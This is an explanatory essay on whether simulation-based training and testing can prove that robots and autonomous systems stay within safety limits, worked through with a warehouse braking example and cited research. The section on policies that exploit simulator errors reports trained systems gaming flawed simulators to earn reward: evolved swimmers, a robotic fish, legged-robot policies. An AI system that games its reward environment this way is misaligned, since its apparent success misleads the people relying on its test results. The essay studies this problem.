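# Whether Training in Simulation Can Show That a Deployed System Will Stay Within Its Limits

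## What simulation-based training is, and what it means for a system to stay within bounds

Simulation-based training is a method of building control software for robots, vehicles and software agents by training it in a computational model of the world before releasing it into the real one. Its main attraction is that it saves time and equipment. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that collecting about 130,000 demonstrations for one robot-learning system took 17 months and 13 physical robots. Another group ran thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot in parallel and trained it to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the result worked on the physical robot.

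Results like these show that simulated practice can make a system good at its task. They leave open whether the same practice can show that the system will stay within stated limits once it is in use. For example, a vehicle might be required to always keep a minimum distance from people, even after the floor, the load or the people's habits have changed. Staying within a limit is a different property from being good at a task, and showing it requires different evidence.

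### How a policy learns in a simulator

A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps a system's observations to its actions. A delivery robot's policy might take in camera images and wheel speeds and output motor commands many times a second.

A *simulator* is a computational model of the system and its surroundings in which developers can train or test a policy. Its transition rule computes the next state of the world from the present state and the chosen action. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) writes the real rule as T_r and the simulated one as T_s, and defines simulation by the approximation T_s ≈ T_r and a similar approximation for sensor readings. The rule may come from physical equations, recorded data or a second neural network, and that choice affects how far anyone can rely on the output. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang,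 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physics simulator may carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its training data and on how well it generalises beyond them. *Synthetic data* is training or test data that a simulator or generative model produces, as opposed to recordings of the world.

Many of these policies come from *reinforcement learning*, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The policy acts, the simulator returns a new state and a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters θ so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Over many repetitions the algorithm tries to raise the expected return,

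J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E denotes the average over the runs that the policy might produce. Designers often express a limit such as "do not hit anything" as a penalty inside this sum. A collision then counts against the policy, but enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it.

A policy trained in a single simulator tends to fit that simulator's peculiarities. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations* that the learner can exploit effects that exist only in the physics engine. The usual countermeasure is *domain randomization*, which trains the policy across many randomly varied versions of a simulator so that it tolerates variation. If ξ stands for the varied parameters (friction, mass, time delays, lighting) and p for the distribution the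 designer draws them from, the goal becomes to maximise the average of J(θ, ξ) over ξ drawn from p. He and Xu describe an early success in which a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

The designer decides what to vary, when and how widely. Most developers sample the physical parameters once per training episode, though Muratore and colleagues say this practice has no rigorous theoretical justification. A robot trained that way may practise on dry floors and on slippery floors without ever practising on a floor that turns slippery halfway along. Developers still choose the ranges largely from experience, as He and Xu note, and the ranges differ a good deal between projects. *ODYSSEY* (2025) lists friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0 for a four-legged robot that handles objects, while *M3imic*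 (2026) lists 0.1 to 1.6 for a whole-body controller that imitates movements. An oily floor with a coefficient of 0.15 is within the *M3imic* range but below the *ODYSSEY* range.

He and Xu describe two methods that replace the plain average with something more cautious. One concentrates on the worst-performing fraction of the simulated versions, and the other trains an opponent to push the robot off balance. Both make the policy more conservative, but they prepare it only for the worst of the simulated cases.

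### Training in a simulator and testing in one

A simulator can be used to train a policy or to test a finished one by predicting how it will behave. Some lack of realism is harmless in training if the policy turns out to work, but in testing, any lack of realism directly affects the prediction.

A case in *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a paper on training robot arms, shows how much these standards can differ. An earlier system had given the pads of its simulated gripper a friction coefficient of 100, far higher than that of any ordinary material. This made training easy because any object stayed fixed between the pads, even when the grasp was physically implausible. The later team found that this setting was a significant source of the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does. But when they lowered the friction too far, policies trained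 from scratch failed to learn at all. They tried coefficients of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and settled on 2. This was a sensible choice for training, where the aim was the lowest friction at which learning still succeeds, but a tester would have chosen the value by measuring the pads.

Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for learned simulators, between learning from imagined experience and using the simulator to evaluate a policy. They argue that an evaluation's value as evidence depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test and whether the simulated conditions cover those of actual use. Independence is easy to lose when one simulator is used for both purposes, because a policy that has learned to exploit an error during training will encounter the same error in the test and pass.

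### Bounds as properties of whole runs

A *bound* is a stated limit on behaviour, such as a minimum distance or a forbidden action, that must hold throughout a run. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the typical form for moving machines as distance(sₜ) ≥ d_safe, where sₜ is the state at time t and d_safe is the required margin. The inequality must hold at every t, so a robot that comes too close for a tenth of a second in an hour-long run breaks the bound.

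*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave computer science an exact account of such requirements. It treats an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set. A *safety property* rules out some bad event. Any violation occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing later in the run can repair it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happen. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the good event may still come. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies the safety property "the robot never touches a person" but violates the liveness property "the robot eventually delivers the parcel."

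Bounds here are safety properties, so a single violation in any run refutes the claim that a system always stays within its bound. A proof of that claim has to cover every run the system can produce, including those nobody has observed.

### A braking example

A warehouse robot illustrates the difference between training success and staying within a bound. The robot travels at 2 m/s and always has 0.6 m of clear floor ahead when it begins to brake. Its bound is to stop within that distance. It trained in a simulator with friction coefficients between 0.4 and 0.8, and learned to travel at this speed because doing so earned the most reward and never led to a collision.

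The example is an idealisation without reaction delay: the robot brakes at once, on level ground, with all the force that friction allows. Friction then slows it at a rate μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Setting the robot's kinetic energy equal to the work done by friction gives the stopping distance

d = v²/(2μg).

The mass cancels out, so a loaded robot stops in the same distance as an empty one.

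| Floor | Friction coefficient μ | Stopping distance | Within 0.6 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the trained range | 0.8 | 0.25 m | Yes |
| Lower end of the trained range | 0.4 | 0.51 m | Yes |
| Limiting case | about 0.34 | 0.60 m | Only just |
| Oily floor | 0.15 | 1.36 m | No |

On every training floor, the robot stops with at least 9 cm to spare. It exceeds the limit when the friction coefficient is below about 0.34, and on the oily floor it overshoots by 0.76 m. It could have stopped in time there at 1.3 m/s, but nothing in its training rewarded slowing down. These figures also assume no delay. At 2 m/s, a delay of 0.045 seconds uses up the whole margin on a floor with a coefficient of 0.4.

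### Absolute, conditional and probabilistic claims

The claim that this robot stops in time can mean three things. The absolute claim is that it stops in time in every run, whatever happens. A *conditional bound* is shown to hold in every case that satisfies a written list of assumptions. For the robot, the list would include a speed of at most 2 m/s, at least 0.6 m of clear floor, level ground, no delay and a friction coefficient of at least 0.34, and the proof is the one-line formula above. A *probabilistic bound* caps the chance of breaking a limit for cases drawn from a stated distribution. An example is that at most one stop in a thousand overshoots on the mixture of floors surveyed in this warehouse last March.

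If the robot exceeds its limit on an oily floor, the absolute claim is false. The conditional bound is still true because it covers only floors with enough friction, but it no longer protects anyone standing in front of the robot. Whether the probabilistic bound still holds depends on how often such floors occurred in the survey and how often they occur now.

It is impossible to guarantee absolutely that a machine in the physical world will stay within its limits. As *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) explains, guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. The review also sorts safety requirements into three levels. The strictest requires a constraint to hold at all times, the next requires it to hold with at least a given probability, and the weakest only encourages it through a penalty or a limit on expected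 cost. These levels describe what a designer requires of the policy, not the strength of the evidence that the policy complies, so a designer can require a hard constraint and still have only a conditional proof that the policy meets it.

A probabilistic claim must also state what its probability applies to. Brunke and colleagues' probabilistic level applies to each time step, whereas *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to remain in its safe set for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. The two probabilities can differ greatly. If the warehouse robot has a 99.9% chance of stopping in time at each stop and makes 500 independent stops in a shift, its chance of completing the shift without an overshoot is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

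### Staying within bounds and performing well on average

Mestres and colleagues observe that standard reinforcement learning optimises task performance without guaranteeing that the policy satisfies safety constraints. A system can perform well on average and still exceed its limits. In the braking example, if friction varies evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, the mean stopping distance is 0.35 m. If one stop in a hundred falls on an oily patch, the mean rises only to 0.36 m, well below the 0.6 m limit, but that one stop exceeds the limit by 0.76 m. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and so makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements.

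A common compromise is to train the policy under a limit on its expected total safety cost. This is closer to a bound, but it limits only the average. Suppose one robot overshoots its stopping limit by 1 cm at every stop, and another overshoots by 1 m at one stop in a hundred. Their expected overshoot is the same, but the first breaks the limit every time and the second does so 1% of the time. Mestres and colleagues note that a suitable choice of cost can make the expected-cost limit imply a probabilistic bound, though the two are not equivalent. If each time step outside the safe set adds 1 to the cost, any run with a violation has a total cost of at least 1, so keeping the expected total below δ also keeps the probability of a violation below δ. But a robot that seldom leaves the safe set, and stays outside for a long time when it does, may meet the probability limit and still exceed the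 cost limit.

### What a run of successes can establish

Testers usually support a probabilistic bound by counting trials without failures. Suppose each trial fails independently with unknown probability p. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they do all succeed, the testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for large n gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 3,000 failure-free trials rule out failure rates above roughly one in a thousand, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million such trials.

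The formula requires independent trials, and a thousand stops on the same patch of floor are closer to one trial than to a thousand. The result also holds only for the distribution sampled. Suppose a simulator draws friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.8 and runs a million braking trials. The robot passes them all, because its stopping distance in that range never exceeds 0.51 m. The testers can then conclude that the failure rate on such floors is below about three in a million. But if one real stop in a hundred is on oil and fails, the real failure rate is 1%, more than three thousand times higher, and another billion trials from the same range would not reveal it.

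### How conditions change

The term *operational design domain* comes from automated driving and means the written set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. For the warehouse robot, it might specify dry, level, sealed concrete with a friction coefficient of at least 0.4, and aisles closed to pedestrians. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it meets in use. It can happen within the operational design domain, because the domain specifies which conditions may occur but not how often. The robot may also meet conditions outside the domain, such as oil on the floor.

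The simplest change is a shift in the value of a parameter that the simulator already contains. If wear lowers the floor's friction coefficient from 0.7 to 0.5, the stopping distance grows from 0.29 m to 0.41 m, but the floor is still within the trained range. A coefficient of 0.36 is outside that range, yet the robot stops in 0.57 m and stays within its bound. At 0.15 it violates the bound. Leaving the trained range therefore removes the support that training gave but does not in itself cause a violation. Widening the range would not by itself prevent violations either. If training covered 0.1 to 1.6 evenly, about 16% of the practice floors would have a coefficient below 0.34, and whether the policy learned to slow down or to accept some collisions would depend on how the reward weighted speed against impact.

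Familiar cases can also become more or less frequent. Suppose that one stop in a thousand happens on an oily patch in summer, and one in fifty in winter, when a leaking forklift works indoors. The kinds of floor are the same, and a conditional bound that assumes enough friction still holds. But the failure rate is twenty times higher, and a probabilistic bound based on the summer frequencies is now wrong.

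A harder case arises when the system encounters something that the simulator does not represent at all. Aljalbout and colleagues list several effects that simulators often omit or simplify, including wear, temperature changes, and the drop in battery voltage under load, which reduces the torque a motor can deliver. In the braking example, a ramp would be such a case because the formula has no term for slope. No friction coefficient within the trained range represents a robot braking downhill, and randomizing the existing parameters more widely does not add a slope parameter.

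People and other machines may change their behaviour because the system is there. Simulated humans, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, are typically simplified agents with predefined movements and basic reactions. But real warehouse staff may learn that the robot always stops for them and start stepping out closer in front of it. If the clear floor shrinks from 0.6 m to 0.4 m, the robot needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.51, so part of the range it trained on becomes unsafe even though the robot and the floor surface are unchanged.

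Finally, the developers may update the system itself. A new version of the policy that raises the cruising speed to 2.5 m/s needs 0.80 m to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.4, so it breaks the bound on floors where the old version was safe. The old version's test record does not establish that the new version will stay within the bound. When updates learn from operating experience, Wang and colleagues describe how an error in the system's observations or predictions can persist, because the behaviour the error causes shapes the data from which the next version learns.

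## The argument that simulation cannot prove a bound, premise by premise

In the braking example, a robot passes every simulated test and then exceeds its limit on an oily floor. The general argument behind that example has four premises.

1. Training raises a policy's average reward over simulated cases.
2. Developers can run only finitely many of those cases.
3. The simulator differs from the world.
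4. In use, the system can meet conditions outside the simulated range.
5. Therefore, success in simulation does not entail that the system will stay within its bound in use.

Success in simulation would prove the bound only if a system that succeeded there could not exceed its limit once deployed. One possible case of a system doing so is therefore enough to show that such success does not prove the bound. It does not follow that the system will exceed its limit, or that success in simulation is worthless as evidence.

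The argument does not need all of its premises. Even with a perfect simulator and a robot that never left the simulated range, a violation could lie among the cases that nobody ran. And if developers ran every case, an error in the friction model could still hide a violation. A proof from simulation therefore has to meet three conditions: the runs must cover every case in the range, the simulator's errors must never make the system look safer than it is by more than the available margin, and the deployed system must stay inside that range. The premise about average reward explains why training alone gives no assurance, but a conclusive test of the finished policy would prove the bound however the policy was trained.

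### Training for a high average

Designers can change what training optimises, for example by limiting the expected safety cost, and some of these methods have theorems about deployment. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proves that the expected safety cost in the real environment is at most d + Lε. Here d is the cost limit imposed in training, ε is the expected error in estimating the real environment's parameters, and L limits how fast the cost can change with those parameters. The theorem limits only the average cost, and its proof assumes that training kept the cost below d in every environment of the simulated family and that the real environment belongs to that family.

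Optimising an average also makes the policy's score too optimistic. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias and show that

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0,

where both maxima are over the policy parameters θ, and Ĵₙ(θ) is the average return over n randomly drawn versions of the simulator. The first term is the score that the best policy for each draw achieves on that draw, averaged over draws. The second is the best score that any single policy could achieve over the whole distribution. The first is at least as large because the optimiser picks whichever policy suits the versions it happened to draw. This bias arises even if the real system belongs to the simulated family.

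Selection has a similar effect on test results. Suppose developers calculate a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of each of 20 candidate policies and deploy the one with the lowest bound. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) proves that confidence in the chosen bound can drop to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The paper also demonstrates the problem with 20 plans for turning an egg in a simulated robot hand, where the uncorrected bound failed more often than its stated error rate. Requiring 99.74% confidence for each policy restores 95% for the chosen one, and with failure-free trials this only doubles the number of runs per policy.

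### Finitely many runs

Every test campaign is finite, so it can easily miss a rare failure. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) prove in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that if a system fails with a small probability p in each independent run, testers who make 1/p runs have at least an e⁻² (about 13.5%) chance of seeing no failure. For very small p, the chance is about 37%. A test of that length cannot reliably distinguish the system from one that never fails.

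But finitely many runs can settle infinitely many cases if the tester knows how the cases are related. In the braking example, the stopping distance v²/(2μg) rises as the friction coefficient μ falls. A single test at the lowest coefficient, 0.4, therefore gives a conditional bound for every floor from 0.4 to 0.8. If the robot stops within 0.6 m at 0.4, it stops within 0.6 m on all of them.

A limit on the rate of change, called a Lipschitz constant, can also extend a test result to a bound over the whole range. Between friction coefficients of 0.4 and 0.8, the stopping distance changes by at most 1.27 m per unit of friction. A test at 0.6 gives a distance of 0.340 m, and every floor in the range has a coefficient within 0.2 of that, so no stopping distance exceeds 0.340 + 0.255 = 0.595 m, which is just inside the allowed distance. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap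 Functions* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constant to extend finitely many samples of a simulator's error to a bound that holds over the entire state space with a stated probability.

Both shortcuts depend on how the whole system behaves, including the policy, not just on the physics of the floor. Suppose a new policy slows the robot to 1 m/s when it detects slipping, but detects it only when the friction coefficient is below 0.25. On the oily floor, at 0.15, the robot now stops in 0.34 m and passes. At 0.30 it detects nothing, travels at 2 m/s and needs 0.68 m to stop. A tester who assumed that the slipperiest floor was the worst one would approve a robot that fails on every floor with a coefficient between 0.25 and about 0.34. Limits on the rate of change can also fail, because contact between objects can turn a small change in conditions into an abrupt change in motion.

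Without such knowledge, the number of cases grows very fast with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of 20 parameters make 10²⁰ combinations, and a simulator completing a million runs a second would need about three million years to try them all. A route with 20 stretches of floor, each with its own friction coefficient, already has 20 parameters before counting load, lighting or people. Even then, the tester would know nothing about the values between the grid points.

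| What the tester knows about 20 parameters | Runs | What success establishes within the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Which end of each parameter's range is worse | 1 | The bound holds throughout the range |
| Each parameter has a worse end, but not which | 2²⁰, about a million | The bound holds throughout the range |
| Nothing, and tests ten values of each | 10²⁰ | The bound holds at the tested combinations |
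| Nothing, and samples at random | 3 million | At 95% confidence, the failure rate is below one in a million for the sampled distribution |

Random sampling avoids the explosion, as the last row shows. Vincent and colleagues stress that their bounds depend on the number of runs and the chosen error rate, not on the complexity of the system. However, these bounds are probabilistic. If a robot fails only when six particular parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, uniform and independent sampling produces that combination about once in a million runs, though in use a cold morning might cause all six together.

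### What a gap does to a small probability

The premise that simulators differ from the world is easy to support. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports a driving simulator in which a vehicle could stop from 10 m/s in less than 3.5 m. On level ground that requires a friction coefficient of at least 1.46. With a coefficient of 0.8 the same stop takes 6.4 m, so a braking test in that simulator would have greatly understated the stopping distance. Simulators also differ from one another, and when two give different results for the same robot, at least one must be inexact. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and Welch, 2026) notes that parameter values identified for one simulator may not carry over to another, because their physics solvers work differently.

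A difference between the simulator and reality need not matter. If a simulator's stopping distances are wrong by at most 2 cm and the robot has 9 cm to spare, the conclusion still holds. The difficulty is greatest for claims about very small probabilities, and a standard measure of distance between distributions can be used to explain why.

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. Write P for the distribution of real runs, Q for the distribution of simulated runs, and δ for the distance between them:

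δ = max |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where A ranges over all sets of runs. One such set contains exactly the runs in which the system breaks its limit. The real failure rate is therefore at most the simulated failure rate plus δ. If the simulated rate is one in a million and δ is 0.01, the guarantee is

0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001,

or about 1%. The real rate may be much lower, but nothing in these two numbers shows that it is. The limit is not just a mathematical worst case, either. In the earlier case of one real stop in a hundred on oil, δ is 0.01 if the other stops match the simulator, and the robot does fail about 1% of the time.

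More simulation would make only the first term more precise. To guarantee a rate of about one in a million, developers would need a δ of about one in a million or less, and they would have to establish it from real runs. A hazard missing from the simulator that occurs once in a million real runs will usually go unnoticed until developers have made about a million real runs, and testing the robot directly would have taken about as long.

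Small errors can also add up over a run. If the simulated and real distributions of the next state differ by at most 0.0001 at every step, the distributions of 1,000-step runs can differ by up to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

Vincent and colleagues' basic bounds assume that the simulator represents the real system exactly, but they also derive versions for an inexact one. For failures, these require a weaker condition than a small total variation distance, namely that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most a specified number α. Differences that make the real system safer therefore do not weaken the guarantee. The bound on the real failure rate still includes all of α, however, and they concede that specifying it "may be challenging". *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) calls the exact calculation of the largest gap over all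 states and inputs "(likely) impossible" as posed, and uses a sampled estimate that holds with a stated probability instead. According to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), current certificates generally work this way, estimating a gap and then compensating for it.

### Accuracy for one policy and not for another

The distance δ is measured between runs, and the runs depend partly on the policy. Each policy therefore has its own δ, so a simulator can be accurate for one policy and badly wrong for another.

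In an influential argument, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye concluded that validating a driving simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy itself. Suppose developers have shown that, for a policy π, the simulator's predicted accident probability is within 10⁻⁹ of the real one. They then replace π with a new policy π′, which with probability 10⁻⁸ does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. Because π never did this, the developers had no occasion to learn how people react to it, and the simulator may well omit that reaction. If so, the simulator is still accurate for π, but for π′ it misses an accident probability ten times as large as the error margin the developers had established.

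The example proves that accuracy for one policy does not guarantee accuracy for another. The conclusion about difficulty is stronger than the example supports, because some parts of a simulator can be checked once and then reused. The friction between a tyre and wet asphalt, for instance, does not depend on which policy commanded the brakes. The argument is strongest where people and other machines respond to what the system does, as when a human driver reacts to an unfamiliar manoeuvre.

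Experiments on a real robot support the point about policies. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, optimised the gait of a small four-legged robot in simulation, using a controller with only two adjustable parameters. Over ten attempts, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in ten seconds in simulation, but only 411 mm on the physical robot, where the results varied widely. The team then ran 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator to map the whole range of gaits. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one appeared to have a single important peak. The regions of good performance overlapped only in one small zone, where simulated and real gaits matched well.

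Mouret and colleagues turned this finding into a method. They used around ten trials on the robot to learn where the simulator was reliable, and searched for gaits that were both fast and reliably simulated. These gaits performed similarly in simulation and in reality, and outperformed those from every other method compared. So learning a simulator's limits can take far fewer real trials than mapping the robot's whole behaviour, which counts against the claim that the two tasks are equally hard. But the experiment measured how far the robot walked in ten seconds, and ten trials are too few to reveal an accident that happens once in a hundred million runs.

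### Policies that exploit simulator errors

A new policy may run into a simulator's errors by chance, but training can also lead it to them, because optimisation favours whatever increases the reward, whether or not it relies on an error. Engineers noticed this long before today's learned policies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by repeated variation and selection. One of its four categories covers cases where evolution exploited bugs that the researchers did not know about.

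In one such case, summarised in the blog post *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (2018), researchers tried to evolve ways of swimming. The simulator advanced the physics in small time steps using Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant within each step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but the evolved creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors accumulated and gave them free energy. Because Lehman and colleagues chose their accounts from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, the anecdotes show that exploitation happens but not how often.

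*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example, a robotic fish whose controller was trained in a simple fluid model. The model calculates thrust from the tail's present speed and keeps no record of the wake. Thrust grows with the square of the speed A · 2πf, where A is the size of the stroke and f its frequency. A 20-degree stroke once a second and a 2-degree flutter ten times a second have the same peak speed, so the model gives them the same thrust. A real fish relies on large strokes that shed vortices. Policies that commanded the motor directly converged on the flutter. Limiting the motor's speed did not prevent this, because the policy reduced the stroke and raised the frequency. The team expected the flutter to fail in water but did not test it there.

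Their remedy is a serious answer to the problem of changing policies. They made the policy act through a rhythm generator whose maximum frequency kept it within the range where they had fitted the fluid model to measurements, so it could no longer produce the flutter. The controller worked on the physical fish without further tuning, even though the simulated motor was quite unlike the real one. A simulator has to be accurate only for the motions that the controller can produce, and designers can restrict those motions. This reduces what they have to validate, but they still have to validate the simulator within the permitted range. The fish came within 5 cm of a stationary target in 11 of 22 trials, which demonstrates transfer but does not come close to proving a bound.

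Simulators that are neural networks can have the same problem. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt a published simulator of a four-legged robot from 10,000 recorded time steps of walking. The rebuilt versions were accurate on recordings held back from training, and policies trained inside them earned higher predicted rewards than a policy trained in the original release. At most 0.2% of episodes in the learned simulators ended in a fall, but when Singh ran the same policies in a conventional physics simulator, they fell in all 80 episodes.

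The recordings contained no falls, so the network had no examples of falling to learn from. Training then took the policies into states far from the recorded ones, where nothing corrected the network's errors. Singh used no physical robot and compared a learned simulator with a hand-built one. That is enough for this argument, because it shows that a simulator can be accurate on recorded data while a policy newly trained in it fails completely.

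### Conditions outside the range, and Doyle's catch

The premise that a system can leave its simulated range is true of most deployments, but not all. A warehouse operator can close the aisles to pedestrians, inspect the floor before every shift and lock the robot whenever someone reports a spill. If these controls never failed, the premise would be false for that warehouse. But the proof would then depend partly on the inspection and the lock, and braking simulations cannot show that those work. The controls also cover only the conditions that somebody listed, so a floor inspection for oil would not address a new ramp.

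The relation between simulated and real conditions matters more than the amount of simulation. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) argues that billions of simulated miles do not make a convincing case for safety unless the developers specify how those miles relate to and cover real situations. For example, a billion simulated miles on an empty, dry road would provide little evidence about how a system behaves at a crowded junction in the rain.

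Alderson and Doyle (2010) wrote in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that simulation and rapid prototyping had become so powerful in engineering generally that "it is relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything", provided that the conditions are idealised enough. The safety researcher David Woods later named this *Doyle's catch*, after the control engineer John Doyle. Woods added that real conditions are usually far from ideal, so an autonomous system must be robust enough to close the gap between the demonstration and real operation.

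Doyle's catch is a practical observation, not a theorem, but it gives a reason to expect failure, whereas the numbered argument shows only that failure is possible. Alderson and Doyle hold that making something work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it work under varied ones. A design may therefore succeed in a demonstration while still lacking most of what it will need. They also insist that robustness has no meaning until someone states which property must stay unchanged and under which disturbances. For the warehouse robot, "robust" might mean that the stopping distance stays below 0.6 m for all friction coefficients above 0.34, but a robot that meets this definition could still exceed that distance on a ramp.

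One of their examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight. It carried two flight computers so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same software, reused from the previous rocket, and both failed for the same reason. The second computer gave no protection against a fault that both shared.

Their paper also contains a good counterexample to general distrust of simulation. The designers of the Boeing 777 relied heavily on modelling and simulation, and by Alderson and Doyle's account the aircraft had flown for more than a decade without a fatality. They also used prototypes and physical tests, and the aircraft was a bounded system whose parts and connections they knew before assembly. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022), a paper on autonomous vehicles, similarly argues that simulation is open to the charge that it is "doomed to succeed" until its users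 have shown that the simulator is a trustworthy approximation of the reality it represents.

### Whether the argument proves too much

A defender of simulation can reply that every other method also depends on assumptions. A proof about a braking controller applies to a model with a friction coefficient that somebody had to choose. A year of accident-free operation covers only finitely many cases, under conditions that may change. If dependence on assumptions disqualifies simulation, it also disqualifies proofs and field tests, and nobody could ever show that a machine will stay within its limits.

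This reply is correct about the absolute claim. No method can establish that claim, so simulation's failure to establish it is no reason to prefer another method. A company that rejects simulation because it "cannot prove safety" and then relies on a month of road tests has not applied the same argument to the road tests.

The methods need different assumptions. A proof can cover every case in its model, even if there are infinitely many, but the model may be wrong. A field test uses the real floor and brakes, so it needs no assumption about a simulator's accuracy, but it samples few cases. Ordinary simulation testing samples its cases and also relies on a model. The argument therefore supports only a demand for a written list of assumptions, with evidence for each. Simulation can meet that demand in favourable cases. For example, the single braking test at the lowest friction coefficient,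 together with the formula, is a conditional proof, just as a formal proof about the same model would be.

### Pessimistic simulators

Another reply is that a simulator need not be accurate if its errors are always on the safe side. Suppose the developers know that the real friction coefficient is never below 0.4, and they simulate every floor with a coefficient 0.1 below the real one. The worst simulated floor then has a coefficient of 0.3, and the robot has to slow to 1.88 m/s to stop within 0.6 m. On the corresponding real floor it stops in 0.45 m. If the simulator is always harsher than the world in every respect that affects the bound, success in the simulator does entail success in use, although the robot moves a little more slowly than it needs to.

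This is a sound strategy, and engineers use safety margins similarly. But the developers must know which direction is harsher, and that can differ between bounds. Low friction is the worst case for stopping, while high friction is the worst case for carrying a tall load, which topples if the robot brakes too hard. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.5 m above the floor and 0.3 m behind the front wheels, full braking tips it forward once the friction coefficient exceeds 0.6. Making the simulated floors artificially slippery therefore overestimates the risk of collision but underestimates the risk of tipping.

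When nobody knows which changes would make a simulator harsher, developers can use the disagreement between many randomised simulators to decide how cautious a policy should be. *SPiDR* (2025) proves that, under stated assumptions and with high probability, the spread of predicted next states bounds the worst gap between the simulated and real dynamics, up to a constant factor and some correction terms. The policy can then avoid actions on which the simulators disagree. But the assumptions have to connect the real system to the randomised family, because simulators can agree and still be wrong, for example about how a robot brakes on a ramp if they all leave out the effect of slope.

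### What one simulated failure can show

Simulation can refute a bound even when it cannot prove one. If the warehouse robot overshoots by 0.76 m on a simulated oily floor, and the simulation is faithful in the respects that matter, then the robot does not always stop within 0.6 m. Simulation is good for finding such counterexamples because it can test dangerous conditions quickly without hurting anyone. The 2024 study of simulated driving found faults in four open-source autopilots this way.

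The counterexample has to reflect how the real system would behave, because a simulator can produce false failures as well as hide real ones. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, which reported the impossible braking distance, traced some of the deficiencies it found to the driving policies and others to the simulator. One way to tell them apart is to search for failures in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found that combining simulators produced a higher proportion of valid failures than using a single one, although the best pairing depended on the driving system under test. Simulators can share an error, so agreement between them does not prove that a failure is real.

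A physical test can often confirm a violation found in simulation. To check the simulated overshoot, the testers need a patch of oil, a foam barrier and a single run of the robot. If the robot overshoots, the run refutes the bound, and the simulation has helped them find the conditions to test. If it stops in time, either the simulator has an error or the real floor differs from the simulated one, and the testers still have no proof that the robot will stop on the next floor.

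## How well simulation predicts the real system, and what a measured gap guarantees

Engineers can measure the sim-to-real gap by running the same policy in a simulator and on the real system and comparing the results. On some machines and tasks the two now agree closely. Turning a measured gap into a guarantee is harder. Several methods do this, but their guarantees cover an average score, a single step of motion or an estimated failure rate, and none of these bounds a whole run.

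### Transfers that worked

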